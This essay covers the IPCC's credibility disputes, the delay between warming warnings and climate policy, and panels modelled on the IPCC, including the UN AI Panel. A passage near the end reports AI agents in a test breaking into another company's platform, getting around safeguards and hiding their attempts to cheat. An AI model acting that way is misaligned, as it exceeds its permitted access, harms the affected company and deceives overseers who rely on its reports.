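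Surveys suggest that the damage to public trust was real but limited. In the United States, the share of adults who thought global warming was happening fell from 71% in late 2008 to 57% in January 2010. *Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust* (Leiserowitz et al., 2013) concluded that the emails had contributed, but that it was mainly people with conservative or strongly individualist views who lost trust in scientists. The effect of the emails is difficult to isolate because a recession and a change of president happened in the same period. Jon Krosnick's polls at Stanford found that about 70% of Americans trusted environmental scientists at least moderately in 2008, 2009 and 2010. By late 2012, the share of Americans who thought warming was happening had returned to about 70%.

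### The InterAcademy Council review

In March 2010 Pachauri and the UN Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to review the IPCC's procedures. It reported that August. According to IISD (2010), the council concluded that the assessment process had been successful overall but that the panel needed to reform its management and strengthen its procedures. The IPCC dealt with the recommendations over four sessions:

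| Recommendation | What the IPCC did |
|---|---|
| Create an executive committee, including outsiders, to act between plenaries | Created one in 2011, without outsiders |
| Appoint an executive director | Kept its existing post of secretary |
| Limit the chair and co-chairs to one assessment | Adopted for later leaders, with room for exceptions |
| Adopt a conflict-of-interest policy | Adopted in 2011 |
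| Enforce the rules on sources without peer review | Tightened them and generally ruled out newspapers and magazines |
| Have review editors pick out the most important comments | Strengthened the editors' role, but authors still answer every comment |
| Describe uncertainty consistently | Issued new guidance in 2010 |
| Plan its communications | Adopted a strategy in 2012 |

The IPCC mostly accepted changes to how authors work and resisted those that would have moved power away from governments. It also adopted a procedure for correcting mistakes, which it had lacked when Cogley found the glacier error. Pachauri refused to resign over that error and stayed until 2015.

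### Does consensus understate or overstate the danger?

The glacier error exaggerated a threat, but some scholars think the IPCC more often understates them. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues argued in *Climate change prediction* (2013) that scientists tend to "err on the side of least drama". Researchers value restraint, so they demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a mild one. They also learn that false alarms bring criticism. In 1992 NASA scientists warned that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring, but a mild end to the winter prevented it, and newspapers accused them of crying wolf. A NASA spokesman then promised no more press releases until the agency had "a complete story to tell".

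Their strongest evidence is sea level. The third assessment projected a rise of less than 2 millimetres a year, but satellites measured 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006. When preparing AR4, the IPCC knew that parts of the West Antarctic ice sheet were changing faster than models could reproduce. It left any future acceleration of the ice flow out of its main estimate, which was a rise of 0.18 to 0.59 metres by 2100. Individual scientists soon published estimates of up to 2 metres.

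A climate scientist objected in a RealClimate (2019) post that such examples show a preference for what scientists can quantify rather than a fear of drama. That may be a better explanation, but the result is the same for someone designing a sea wall, because leaving a process out of the total treats its contribution as zero.

Newer evidence also points to exaggeration. *Divergence in Climate Change Communication* (Galiani, Mettola La Giglia and Sosa, 2026) used language models to score about 114,000 pairs of matching claims from the IPCC's technical summaries, its Summaries for Policymakers and newspapers. In all six assessments, the policymakers' summaries leaned towards the severe end of the technical evidence, though they stayed within the accepted ranges. In *Does the IPCC Exaggerate Climate Science?*, Pielke, a longstanding critic of the panel, puts the shift at between 4% and 13% of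 the maximum possible on the study's scale. He cautions that the paper is preliminary and its data are not yet available.

Brysse and colleagues compared projections with what later happened, while Galiani and colleagues compared one IPCC document with another. Pielke believes the second study refutes the first, but both could be right, because a summary can stress the top of a range that is itself too low.

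The other charge of exaggeration concerns RCP8.5, a scenario of very high emissions. Researchers designed it in 2011 to represent roughly the 90th percentile of futures without climate policy, and it implied about 4.3 °C of warming by the end of the century. Many researchers then presented it as "business as usual". It assumed a huge expansion of coal that did not happen, and in April 2026 the scientists who design scenarios for the next round of models called emissions that high implausible. Their new high scenario leads to about 3.3 °C. President Trump claimed that the IPCC had admitted its projections were wrong. McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026) pointed out in *Trump's false claims about the IPCC and 'RCP8.5' climate scenario* that the IPCC neither writes nor retires scenarios. But the IPCC featured RCP8.5 and its successor prominently in two assessments, so it shares some responsibility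 for how people interpreted the scenarios.

The IPCC's projections have not erred consistently in one direction. Projections of global temperature show no consistent bias when the forcing is correct. Projections of sea-level rise and Arctic ice loss were too low because the models handled ice badly, while the highest emissions scenarios were too high. The two errors can occur together. In AR6, the IPCC tried to correct its earlier underestimate by warning that a sea-level rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 could not be ruled out, but it calculated that figure for a high emissions scenario that scientists have now abandoned.

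## Why did policy follow the warnings by decades?

Governments adopted a climate treaty 96 years after a scientist first calculated that burning coal could warm the world. The delay between warning and policy was shorter than that, because the first people to predict the warming did not think it was dangerous.

### The warnings, 1896 to 1988

**1896.** The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius was looking for the cause of the ice ages, according to NASA Earth Observatory's *Svante Arrhenius*. Arrhenius, in *On the Influence of Carbonic Acid in the Air*, asked whether heat-absorbing gases affect the temperature of the ground. His answer was that doubling the CO2 in the air would warm it by about 5 °C. He expected the doubling to take a thousand years and thought a little warming would be fine, as Archer and Pierrehumbert (2011) explain in *The Sky is Rising!*

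In 1938, Guy Callendar, an English steam engineer, claimed in *The artificial production of carbon dioxide and its influence on temperature* that global warming had already begun. He calculated that CO2 from fuel was warming the world by 0.003 °C a year. Temperature records showed a rise of about 0.005 °C a year, according to Physics World. His temperature record has held up well, but Archer and Pierrehumbert think he misread the cause, since human influence did not exceed natural variation until the 1970s. He also welcomed a little warming. Most scientists found his argument implausible, according to the American Institute of Physics' *The Carbon Dioxide Greenhouse Effect*.

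Charles David Keeling began precise measurements of atmospheric CO2 in 1958 and soon found the concentration rising every year, although many scientists had assumed that the oceans would absorb most of the extra CO2. The concentration rose from 314 parts per million in 1958 to 334 in 1979. The measurements proved that CO2 was accumulating, but not that it was warming the planet.

In 1965, President Johnson's science advisers warned him about CO2 in *Restoring the Quality of Our Environment*. They expected CO2 levels to rise about 25% by 2000 and cited calculations that implied 0.6 to 4 °C of warming, which they thought was probably too high. They said the effects could not yet be predicted quantitatively. The world had cooled by about 0.1 °C between 1940 and 1960. The advisers suggested studying whether spreading reflective particles over the oceans, at about $500 million a year, could offset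 the warming, but their conclusions on CO2 did not mention burning less fuel.

The White House asked the National Academy of Sciences how far it could trust predictions that CO2 would warm the climate. In *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (1979), Charney, Arakawa and colleagues estimated that doubling CO2 would warm the world by about 3 °C, give or take 1.5 °C. They had looked for overlooked effects that could make the warming negligible and found none. They also thought the oceans might delay the warming by decades, so that people would notice it only after a substantial change had become inevitable. The foreword warned that a wait-and-see policy "may mean waiting until it is too late".

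In 1988, James Hansen told a US Senate committee that global warming had begun. In *Greenhouse Effect and Global Climate Change*, Hansen (1988) said he was 99% confident that the warming of the past 30 years was a real trend and not chance. He attributed it to the greenhouse effect with "a high degree of confidence", but gave no number. Reporters applied the 99% figure to the cause as well. The Press Herald reported only a 1% chance that he was wrong to blame man-made gases, and Craig (2008) repeated the mistake in Columbia University's magazine 20 years later. Within weeks, the testimony had led several members of Congress to sponsor bills to regulate CO2.

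The delay that needs explaining starts around 1979, when an official body first gave a government a confident estimate of serious warming. The climate treaty came 13 years later, in 1992, and binding targets took effect in 2005, 26 years after the estimate.

### Was the science too uncertain?

Uncertainty is a good explanation for the delay before 1979. In 1977 the National Academies' *Overview and Recommendations* concluded that reliable estimates of climate change might take decades. Politicians also had no warming to point to. The world had, if anything, cooled since mid-century, as the World Economic Forum's *Scientists predicted climate change 40 years ago* (2019) notes, and some newspapers were speculating about an ice age.

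Scientific uncertainty explains much less of the delay after 1979. The IPCC's first assessment, in 1990, gave the same range of warming for a doubling of CO2 as Charney's group had, 1.5 to 4.5 °C. Governments adopted both the UNFCCC and Kyoto before anyone had narrowed that range, so uncertainty of that size evidently did not stop them from signing treaties.

People who accepted similar numbers also drew opposite conclusions from them. In 1983 an academy committee under the physicist William Nierenberg expected substantial warming but advised the government to do more research before trying to move the country away from fossil fuels. Nierenberg had sat on the board that issued the Charney report, which warned against waiting. The disagreement was mainly about whether acting early was worth the cost.

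### The cost of leaving fossil fuels

In 1980 coal, oil and gas supplied about nine-tenths of the world's commercial energy, and most of it had no cheap replacement. The response to ozone depletion suggests how much this mattered. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy ozone. Governments agreed to limit the gases in 1987, although manufacturers had disputed the science and much of it was still unsettled. But only a few companies made the gases, and the largest, DuPont, expected to sell the substitutes. People also feared that ozone loss would cause skin cancer, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of cost.

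Countries did move away from fossil fuels when they had a domestic reason to. France built nuclear reactors after the 1973 oil crisis to import less oil. Climate played almost no part in the decision, but France's CO2 emissions fell by more than a fifth during the 1980s.

Cost also explains why politicians who agreed on little else resisted a treaty. In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any agreement that would seriously harm the economy or that spared developing countries from limits. But cost doesn't explain why many governments went on subsidising fossil fuels, when cutting emissions by ending those subsidies would have saved them money.

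### What Exxon knew and what it told the public

Oil companies followed the research closely. The National Research Council's *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (1979), known as the Charney report, lists Dayton Clewell, who had retired from Mobil Oil, as a member of the board that issued it. Exxon employed its own climate modellers.

*Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) compared 16 temperature projections, from company memos and scientific papers dated 1977 to 2003, with the warming that occurred. The average projection was 0.20 ± 0.04 °C of warming per decade, about the same as those of university and government scientists. The paper reports that 63 to 83% of the projections were accurate, depending on how they are counted. Ten of the 16 matched the observed warming (63%), but some of the 16 were high and low scenarios in a single graph. If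 each graph or table counts once, ten of 12 matched (83%). After correcting for wrong assumptions about greenhouse gases, the share is 75% on either count.

They also calculated a skill score, which compares a projection's error with the error of assuming that nothing will change:

skill = 1 − (error of the projection ÷ error of assuming no change)

A perfect projection scores 100%, and a projection no more accurate than assuming no change scores zero. Exxon's projections averaged 67%, and those from its own models averaged 72%. The three scenarios Hansen showed the Senate scored between 38% and 66%. Exxon's earliest projection, from 1977, was among its least accurate and overstated the warming.

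Supran and Oreskes have helped plaintiffs suing oil companies and have supported campaigns against them, which is a reason to check their work. But the documents are public, and the method is the one Hausfather and colleagues used to test other climate models.

Exxon's scientists developed nearly all of the company's models with academics, and five of the 12 documents in the study were peer-reviewed papers. Exxon knew about as much as everyone else in the field, so the study doesn't prove, as is often claimed, that the company hid the truth about warming. The better charge is that its executives told the public something different from what its scientists had found. In 2000 its chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that science could not yet confirm that fossil fuels had caused significant warming. He had some excuse, because the company's scientists had predicted that the human effect would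 become detectable between 1995 and 2005. His successor, Rex Tillerson, had none in 2013, when he still spoke of uncertainty about what mainly drives climate change.

Industry opposition became organised only after Hansen's testimony. Oil, coal and car companies formed the Global Climate Coalition in 1989 to lobby against emissions limits. In 1998 a group convened by the American Petroleum Institute drafted a plan to make ordinary citizens aware of "uncertainties in climate science". Such campaigns can't explain the inaction of the early 1980s, and the public and the Senate already disliked the cost of cutting emissions. The campaigns probably did most harm in the United States in the 1990s and 2000s, when they gave politicians a respectable reason not to act.

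### When Democrats and Republicans parted

In 1997 just under half of both Democrats and Republicans told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008 about three-quarters of Democrats said so, but only about two-fifths of Republicans. The gap was still there in 2022, when the Pew Research Center found that 78% of Democrats and 23% of Republicans saw climate change as a major threat to the country.

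Polarisation can't have caused the delay before Kyoto, because the parties' supporters agreed until 1997. It helps explain why the United States has since joined and left agreements as the presidency changed hands.

One explanation for the split is that voters take cues from politicians. The parties in Congress had been moving further apart on the environment since the early 1990s, before the public divided over warming. Jon Krosnick and colleagues surveyed Americans before and after President Clinton's campaign for climate action in the autumn of 1997, ahead of the Kyoto conference. Belief in warming rose sharply among strong Democrats and hardly at all among strong Republicans. Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula later found that decades of US news coverage had quoted politicians far more than organised sceptics. Republican voters seemed to be reacting against prominent Democrats as much as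 following their own leaders. That would explain why the gap between the parties' voters was already wide in 2008, even though the Republican presidential candidate, John McCain, supported a cap on emissions.

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, proposed that people reason towards whatever their group believes. One person's opinion about the climate has no effect on the climate, but she can lose friends over it. If so, better reasoners should be more divided, because they are better at defending their group's view. In 2012 he and his colleagues reported this pattern in a survey of about 1,500 Americans. They then asked people to interpret a table of numbers. When the table was about a skin cream, people who were good with numbers did better. When the same numbers were about gun control, those people divided most sharply along party lines.

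The survey result has held up, but the experimental result has not. In 2017, Ballarini and Sloman failed to replicate the extra bias among numerate people, and in 2023 so did Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, using a large, nationally representative US sample. James Druckman and Mary McGrath pointed out in 2019 that people who want the right answer will also disagree if they trust different sources. Well-informed voters know best what their side's sources say, so cues could produce Kahan's survey pattern without any bias in reasoning. The evidence therefore favours the cue account, although the two accounts overlap.

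### What can better messages change?

Researchers have tested many ways of persuading people about climate change. They usually report effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary, and by convention consider an effect of 0.2 small.

The best-studied message about climate change is that nearly all climate scientists agree. Van Stekelenburg and colleagues (2022) combined 43 experiments that tested messages of this kind on climate and other contested science. The messages raised people's estimates of scientific agreement by 0.55 standard deviations but their own belief in the finding by only 0.12. A 2024 test in 27 countries found slight effects on belief and worry, and no direct effect on support for public action.

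Frightening messages about climate change can get attention without getting people to act. In 2024 Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues published a trial of 11 messages and exercises on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Gloomy facts increased willingness to share climate information by 12 percentage points, the most of any approach. But none of the approaches got people to do more of a tedious task that funded tree planting, and the gloomy facts made them do less. The largest gains in belief and policy support were 2 to 3 points. Hopeful messages can also fail, since Hornsey and Fielding (2016) found that good news about emissions made people feel less at risk and less motivated to act.

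People seem easier to persuade about climate change when the messenger is from their own side. Goldberg and colleagues (2021) ran a month of online advertisements in two competitive congressional districts, featuring speakers such as a retired Air Force general and a former Republican congressman. Republicans' acceptance that warming is real, human-caused and harmful rose by several percentage points.

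Few of these studies measured whether the effects lasted. In one that did, Nyhan, Porter and Wood (2022) gave Americans news articles about climate science and questioned them again over the following weeks. The articles made beliefs more accurate at first, but the improvement soon faded, and reading a sceptical opinion piece also undid it. A single message is therefore unlikely to compete with what people hear from politicians every week.

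### Warnings about AI

People who warn about AI have a weaker consensus to report than climate scientists do. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median respondent put the chance of human extinction or a similarly bad outcome at 5%, and opinions varied widely. An honest warning would have to describe that disagreement, and even telling people that climate scientists almost all agree changed beliefs only slightly. Hansen's experience also suggests stating a confidence level for each claim, so that "this model can find security flaws" is kept separate from "models like it will escape control", though reporters may still merge them.

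Critics have worried that talk of extinction distracts people from AI's present harms, such as discrimination and disinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about it and did not reduce their concern about present harms.

Unlike Exxon's leaders, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have warned the public, signing a statement in 2023 that AI poses a risk of extinction. But outsiders depend more on what AI companies disclose than they did on what Exxon disclosed. University scientists could build climate models as good as Exxon's, whereas nobody outside an AI company can test an unreleased model without the company's permission.

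AI had not yet divided Americans by party in 2025. Pew found that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about its growing use. In a Gallup survey the same year, 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed development. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ban on state AI laws.

Trust in the regulator already differed by party, however. With a Republican in the White House, 54% of Republicans but only 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. Climate polls in 1997 showed about as small a gap between the parties as AI polls did in 2025, but by 2008 the gap on climate was more than 30 points. If voters do follow cues, people who want action on AI risk should worry less about how they word their warnings than about whether the issue becomes identified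 with one party.

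## What happened when other fields, including AI, copied the IPCC?

Scientists who study biodiversity, pollution and drug-resistant infections have all asked governments for something like the IPCC, and since 2018 so have people who worry about AI. They mainly want governments to accept findings about a disputed danger, as the IPCC has got them to do on climate. In return, the IPCC gives governments a good deal of control over its reports. Each panel modelled on it has had to decide how much of that control to give governments, and the AI panels have given the least.

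### Biodiversity

The closest copy of the IPCC is the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES). Ninety-four governments founded it in Panama City in 2012, and it now has around 150 members. Like the IPCC, it has a plenary, unpaid authors and line-by-line approval of summaries.

Its founders also made some changes to the IPCC model. The governing bodies of environmental treaties can request reports from IPBES, as governments can. Authors draw on the knowledge of indigenous peoples and local communities as well as on journals. IPBES mostly publishes reports on single subjects, such as invasive species, rather than assessing the whole field at once. According to Oweke's *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, an IPBES assessment takes about three years, compared with six or seven for an IPCC cycle.

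IPBES's first report, in 2016, was on bees and other pollinators. Two of the report's authors worked for Syngenta and Bayer, which sell insecticides that many scientists suspected of harming bees. Axel Hochkirch and two colleagues complained about this in *Nature* in 2014, and the next month, while the report was still being written, governments adopted a conflict-of-interest policy for IPBES. After the report came out, about a dozen countries formed a coalition and promised national plans to protect pollinators.

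The best-known IPBES report, the 2019 global assessment, estimated that around a million species faced extinction. In December 2022 governments repeated that estimate in the Kunming-Montreal framework, a set of 23 biodiversity targets for 2030. The report also ranked the causes of biodiversity loss, with the way people use land and sea first, and several of the targets each address one of those causes. But the target that got the most attention, protecting 30% of land and sea, came from a separate campaign by scientists and conservation groups.

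So IPBES has changed governments' written commitments, but it is much less certain whether it has changed what they do. Governments fully met none of their 20 previous targets by the 2020 deadline, and it is too early to judge the new ones.

### Chemicals and drug resistance

In June 2025, governments meeting in Uruguay founded a panel on chemicals, waste and pollution. Companies have registered more than 350,000 chemicals and mixtures for sale, and the main treaties restrict only a small fraction of them. Like the IPCC, the panel has a plenary of governments, but its tasks also include "horizon scanning", or looking for dangers that no government has asked about yet. This suits the field because new substances reach the market faster than toxicologists can test them.

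As with bees, the hardest question was what role industry should have. In 2023, Andreas Schäffer and colleagues called for strict rules on conflicts of interest because chemical companies had long disputed evidence against their products. The founders left several of the panel's working rules to later meetings.

The plan for a panel on antimicrobial resistance, the ability of germs to survive the drugs that used to kill them, departs further from the IPCC. In September 2024 the UN General Assembly invited four international agencies, including the World Health Organization, to consult governments and then set up an *independent* panel. That is closer to the design the UN later chose for AI.

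### The ozone panels answer narrower questions

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on gases that destroy the ozone layer, uses scientists differently. Its members must review their controls against the latest evidence at least every four years. Three panels supply that evidence, one on the atmosphere, one on the effects of ozone loss, and one on technology and economics. Governments do not approve the wording of the panels' reports.

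The technology panel mainly answers specific questions from the treaty's members. For example, rich countries had until 2005 to phase out methyl bromide, a gas that farmers used to sterilise soil. They could request exemptions for crops with no good alternative, specifying the crop and tonnage each time. A committee of specialists advised how much was justified, and the members then decided. The exemptions they granted to the United States fell from over 9,000 tonnes for 2005 to a few hundred a decade later.

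This kind of advice could also speed up the treaty's phase-outs. In 1990 governments agreed that rich countries would stop producing halons, gases used in fire extinguishers, by 2000. A committee of mostly fire-protection specialists then found that recycled stocks could cover the remaining needs, and in 1992 governments moved the deadline up to 1994.

Many of these specialists worked for companies that made or used the gases. Edward Parson argued in his history of the treaty, *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), that this helped, because they knew which substitutes worked and solved one another's problems at the meetings. The conflict of interest was also more manageable than it would be in AI, because rival companies could check most of the claims, such as whether a fumigant killed the worms, and governments had already decided to phase the gases out. A panel on AI has no treaty members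 to ask it how to carry out such a decision.

### Proposals for an IPCC for AI

France and Canada made the first attempt in December 2018, when Emmanuel Macron and Justin Trudeau announced an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence modelled on the IPCC. The Trump administration objected that the panel could hold back innovation. The project launched in 2020 as the Global Partnership on AI, which included the United States as a founding member but did not produce regular assessments of the science.

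In October 2023, shortly before the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England, a group including Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed an International Panel on AI Safety. It would report regularly on what AI systems could do, what risks they posed and how soon, and leave policy to governments. Both men ran companies whose products the panel would assess. That doesn't make the proposal wrong, but it is a difference from the IPCC, which oil companies never campaigned for.

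In the same year, Lewis Ho and colleagues, several of them at Google DeepMind, considered a similar body in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*. They pointed out that little research existed on the risks of advanced AI, so a panel might have no consensus to report, a difficulty that climate scientists did not have in 1988.

Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment and the University of Oxford argued in 2024 that one body could not do everything. They suggested that the UN run a broad, inclusive assessment of AI while a smaller group of independent experts focused on the risks of the most advanced systems. By 2026 roughly that arrangement existed, though nobody had planned it.

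### The International AI Safety Report

The smaller group began at the Bletchley summit, where governments asked Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, to lead a review of the evidence on AI safety. Bengio's team published an interim version in May 2024 and the first full International AI Safety Report, with 96 contributing experts, in January 2025. The second report followed in February 2026. The team published two shorter updates between the full reports because a yearly report was going out of date too quickly.

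About 30 governments, along with the UN, the EU and the OECD, nominated experts to an advisory panel. The advisers could comment on drafts, but Bengio and the writers he had chosen decided the content. The British government paid for the work, and its AI Security Institute ran the secretariat. This arrangement made the report quick to produce and let the writers describe disagreements openly. But governments had not approved the text, so they could easily ignore the findings. The United States had backed the first report, but *Time* magazine reported that it withheld its support from the second, which it could do without raising any objection.

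### The UN AI Panel

A broader UN panel took longer to set up. *Governing AI for Humanity*, a UN advisory group's report published in September 2024, recommended an international scientific panel, and governments promised one in a UN agreement on technology the same month. In August 2025 the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote, creating the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN AI Panel). Its 40 members serve as individuals for three years, and no more than two can come from the same country or employer. The panel covers only non-military uses of AI.

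More than 2,600 people were candidates for the 40 places. Three UN bodies reviewed them and Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a list, according to AP (2026). Such appointments usually pass without a vote, but the United States demanded one on 12 February 2026. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). The United States and Paraguay voted against it, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained.

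The US delegate, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel "a significant overreach" and told the Assembly that AI governance was "not a matter for the U.N. to dictate". The panel cannot dictate anything, so this objection is to what might follow from its reports. She also complained that the selection had lacked transparency. Ukraine objected to one member, a Russian expert whom it accused of close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank.

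The United States cannot keep Americans off the panel, and two professors from US universities are members, but the lack of US support is a serious weakness. The panel estimates that the country has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers. The IPCC included the largest emitters from the start, and the United States left only after 37 years.

The panel first met in March 2026 and released its *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) on 1 July. By then, its members had met once in person, for three days, and over 60 times online. They concluded that AI's capabilities were growing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them, and that there was no scientific guarantee that AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, would obey their instructions. They also described an "evidence dilemma" in which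 governments need evidence before they act, but by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act.

The panel took that idea from the International AI Safety Report, which it cites. Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. Governments should therefore not treat agreement between the two bodies as independent confirmation.

The UN AI Panel timed its report for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The dialogue is a yearly forum where governments and others exchange views and the co-chairs summarise the discussion. Governments do not negotiate a binding text there, whereas the IPCC's reports feed into a treaty process with deadlines. A comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026).

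### Four panels side by side

| | IPCC | IPBES | UN AI Panel | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the authors | Working-group bureaus, mostly from government nominations | An expert panel, mostly from government nominations | The Secretary-General proposes, the General Assembly appoints | The chair |
| Who approves the text | Governments, line by line for the summary | Governments, line by line for the summary | The 40 members, by broad consensus | The chair and writers |
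| Length of cycle | Five to seven years | About three years for each report | One year, plus short briefs | One year, plus updates |
| Funding | Voluntary payments, mostly by governments | Voluntary payments, mostly by governments | Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund | The British government |
| Sources of evidence | Published research, mostly peer-reviewed | Published research, and indigenous and local knowledge | Research, preprints, company documents and news | Research, preprints and company documents |

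AI researchers publish most of their important results as preprints, which are papers released before any journal has reviewed them. A panel that waited for journals would be describing systems that companies had already replaced. The UN panel also cites Reuters, the *Guardian* and a statement that OpenAI issued with a private funding round. The IPCC has generally ruled out newspapers and magazines since its error about Himalayan glaciers.

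Speed also left little time for checking. IPCC drafts go through three rounds of review, while the UN panel planned to consult outside experts widely only after its preliminary report. Some small errors got through. A passage on mental health seems to swap two references, citing a psychiatric association for a claim about approvals by the US Food and Drug Administration, and the Food and Drug Administration for a claim about what psychologists use. The panel also refers to a "general purpose AI partnership" run with the OECD, presumably meaning the Global Partnership on AI (both shorten to GPAI). Neither error affects a conclusion, but the IPCC's glacier date was a slip too, and the panel's 2027 report will need a proper review.

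The panel's speed also lets it respond to recent events. On 21 September 2026 it issued its first thematic brief, on an incident that summer in which AI agents in an OpenAI test had broken into another company's platform. The IPCC takes years to produce even its special reports. The experts found that the agents had got around safeguards and hidden their attempts to cheat, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. On the day the brief came out, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must remain under human control. Diplomats must already have drafted that declaration, so the brief can't be credited with it, but it gave those governments an official document to cite.

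### Independence from companies

A week after the preliminary report came out, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden published a critique, *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026). It pointed out that the panel had named its donors but had not disclosed how much each gave or on what conditions, and had not published its members' interests. The researchers objected that outsiders could not check for bias, but they did not accuse anyone of it. Dignum was not an opponent of the panel and had sat on the UN group that recommended it.

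The worry about members' interests is reasonable, because by Oweke's count four of the 40 have their main job at a large US technology company. The preliminary report's passage on open-source AI lists models made by Google and by Sber, a Russian state-owned bank, among others. The panel includes a Google DeepMind executive and the Russian expert to whom Ukraine objected. Both models belong on such a list, so including them doesn't show bias. But readers can't tell whether anyone with a stake in a product helped decide what the panel wrote about it, and published declarations of interests would let them judge.

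The panel does have some protection. Its members have promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source, and the staff who help edit its reports answer to the panel on questions of substance. The promise rules out taking orders from an employer, but it doesn't address a member who sincerely shares her employer's outlook. IPBES had the same problem with two authors from pesticide companies and dealt with it by adopting disclosure rules, which was not much of a burden.

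In September, the journalist Nafeez Ahmed made the stronger allegation, in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026), that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assesses. He also reported that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest. Such ties do not show that any donor influenced a finding, but they make it harder for the panel to keep naming its donors without explaining how it manages its ties to them.

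Tucker and colleagues also found a contradiction in the panel's use of evidence. The panel warns that AI companies conduct many of the safety tests on their own systems, but it relies heavily on figures from those companies or from groups close to them. One example is the estimate that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. The criticism is fair, but the panel had few alternatives, because the institutions that could test the best models independently are, in the panel's word, "embryonic". It could still label each figure by who produced it and how much access they had, so that readers don't mistake a company's claim about its own model for an outsider's measurement.

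They also objected that the panel had smoothed over its disagreements, although its mandate is to record them. The members affirmed a "broad consensus", and The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026) quotes Ressa as saying that they included only findings with wide scientific support. The panel did list subjects on which it could not reach a firm conclusion, including AI's effects on jobs and productivity. But it wrote that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes" without giving a confidence level, which the IPCC would have required. According to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*, Bengio later distinguished between what scientists know about these risks and what they can only plausibly extrapolate, and said experts still disagree about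 the second. Including that distinction would have improved the preliminary report.

The complaint that the panel favoured catastrophic risks over everyday harms seems weaker. Its members also wrote at length about child safety, human rights and the thousands of languages that AI systems handle badly. In one study they cite, translation software turned "intravenous antibiotics" in Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and Ethiopia, into "intravenous insecticides".

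Tucker and colleagues proposed remedies: a published method for weighing evidence and settling disputes, records of meetings, open treatment of minority views, a standing committee on conflicts of interest, and pooled funding that no donor can earmark. The IPCC already has several of these. In February, the British delegate had similarly urged the new members to agree on working procedures and publish them.

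### Independence from governments

Almost every government in the negotiations wanted to keep companies at a distance, but they disagreed about how much influence governments themselves should have over the panel. Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, recalls that his side wanted a loose link through which governments could guide the panel's administration and have more say in nominating experts. Rich countries refused any channel for political influence. The two sides settled on a vague resolution that didn't say how the panel should work.

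No plenary of governments sets the UN panel's rules, so its members have to write their own, and most have little experience of UN politics. Oweke considers this freedom valuable but risky, because the panel, like the IPCC, needs the trust of both governments and scientists. He thinks it can earn governments' trust by being open about its procedures and representing different regions and points of view.

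He also describes a third source of pressure, the UN itself, whose agencies compete for money and for control of AI policy. Governments did not want to give the secretariat to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, but that office coordinates it, with help from other agencies' staff. Tucker and colleagues want the secretariat clearly separated from the office because the office has its own policy aims.

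Governments can still contest the panel from outside. In late November 2026, a General Assembly committee approved a Russian resolution about supporting the panel and the Global Dialogue. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it. The vote was 79 to 57, with Brazil, India and China in favour, according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026). EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which draws on a UN press release, reports 47 abstentions, while Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* reports 42. The full Assembly was due to consider the resolution in December.

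The 57 opponents included the United States, the EU countries, Britain and Japan. Most of them had voted for the panel's members in February, and they had not since turned against the panel. Canada called its objections mainly procedural, and Ireland, speaking for the EU, complained that the text was an attempt to prejudge another UN negotiation. A Russian diplomat said his country wanted to widen developing countries' access to AI and prevent a monopoly by a few companies and states. CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026) reports that Western countries objected most to the passages on sharing technology. Mexico voted in favour but asked the others to respect the existing mandates of the panel and dialogue. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take part in the second dialogue.

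Researchers at Oxford have proposed two-thirds votes as a way for an AI panel to avoid the deadlocks that consensus causes. In a body of 195 governments, it would then take 66 to block a decision. The eight that Down To Earth listed as wanting later dates for the IPCC's seventh assessment could not have held it up alone. The two UN votes of 2026 show how the rule would work in practice, if abstentions don't count:

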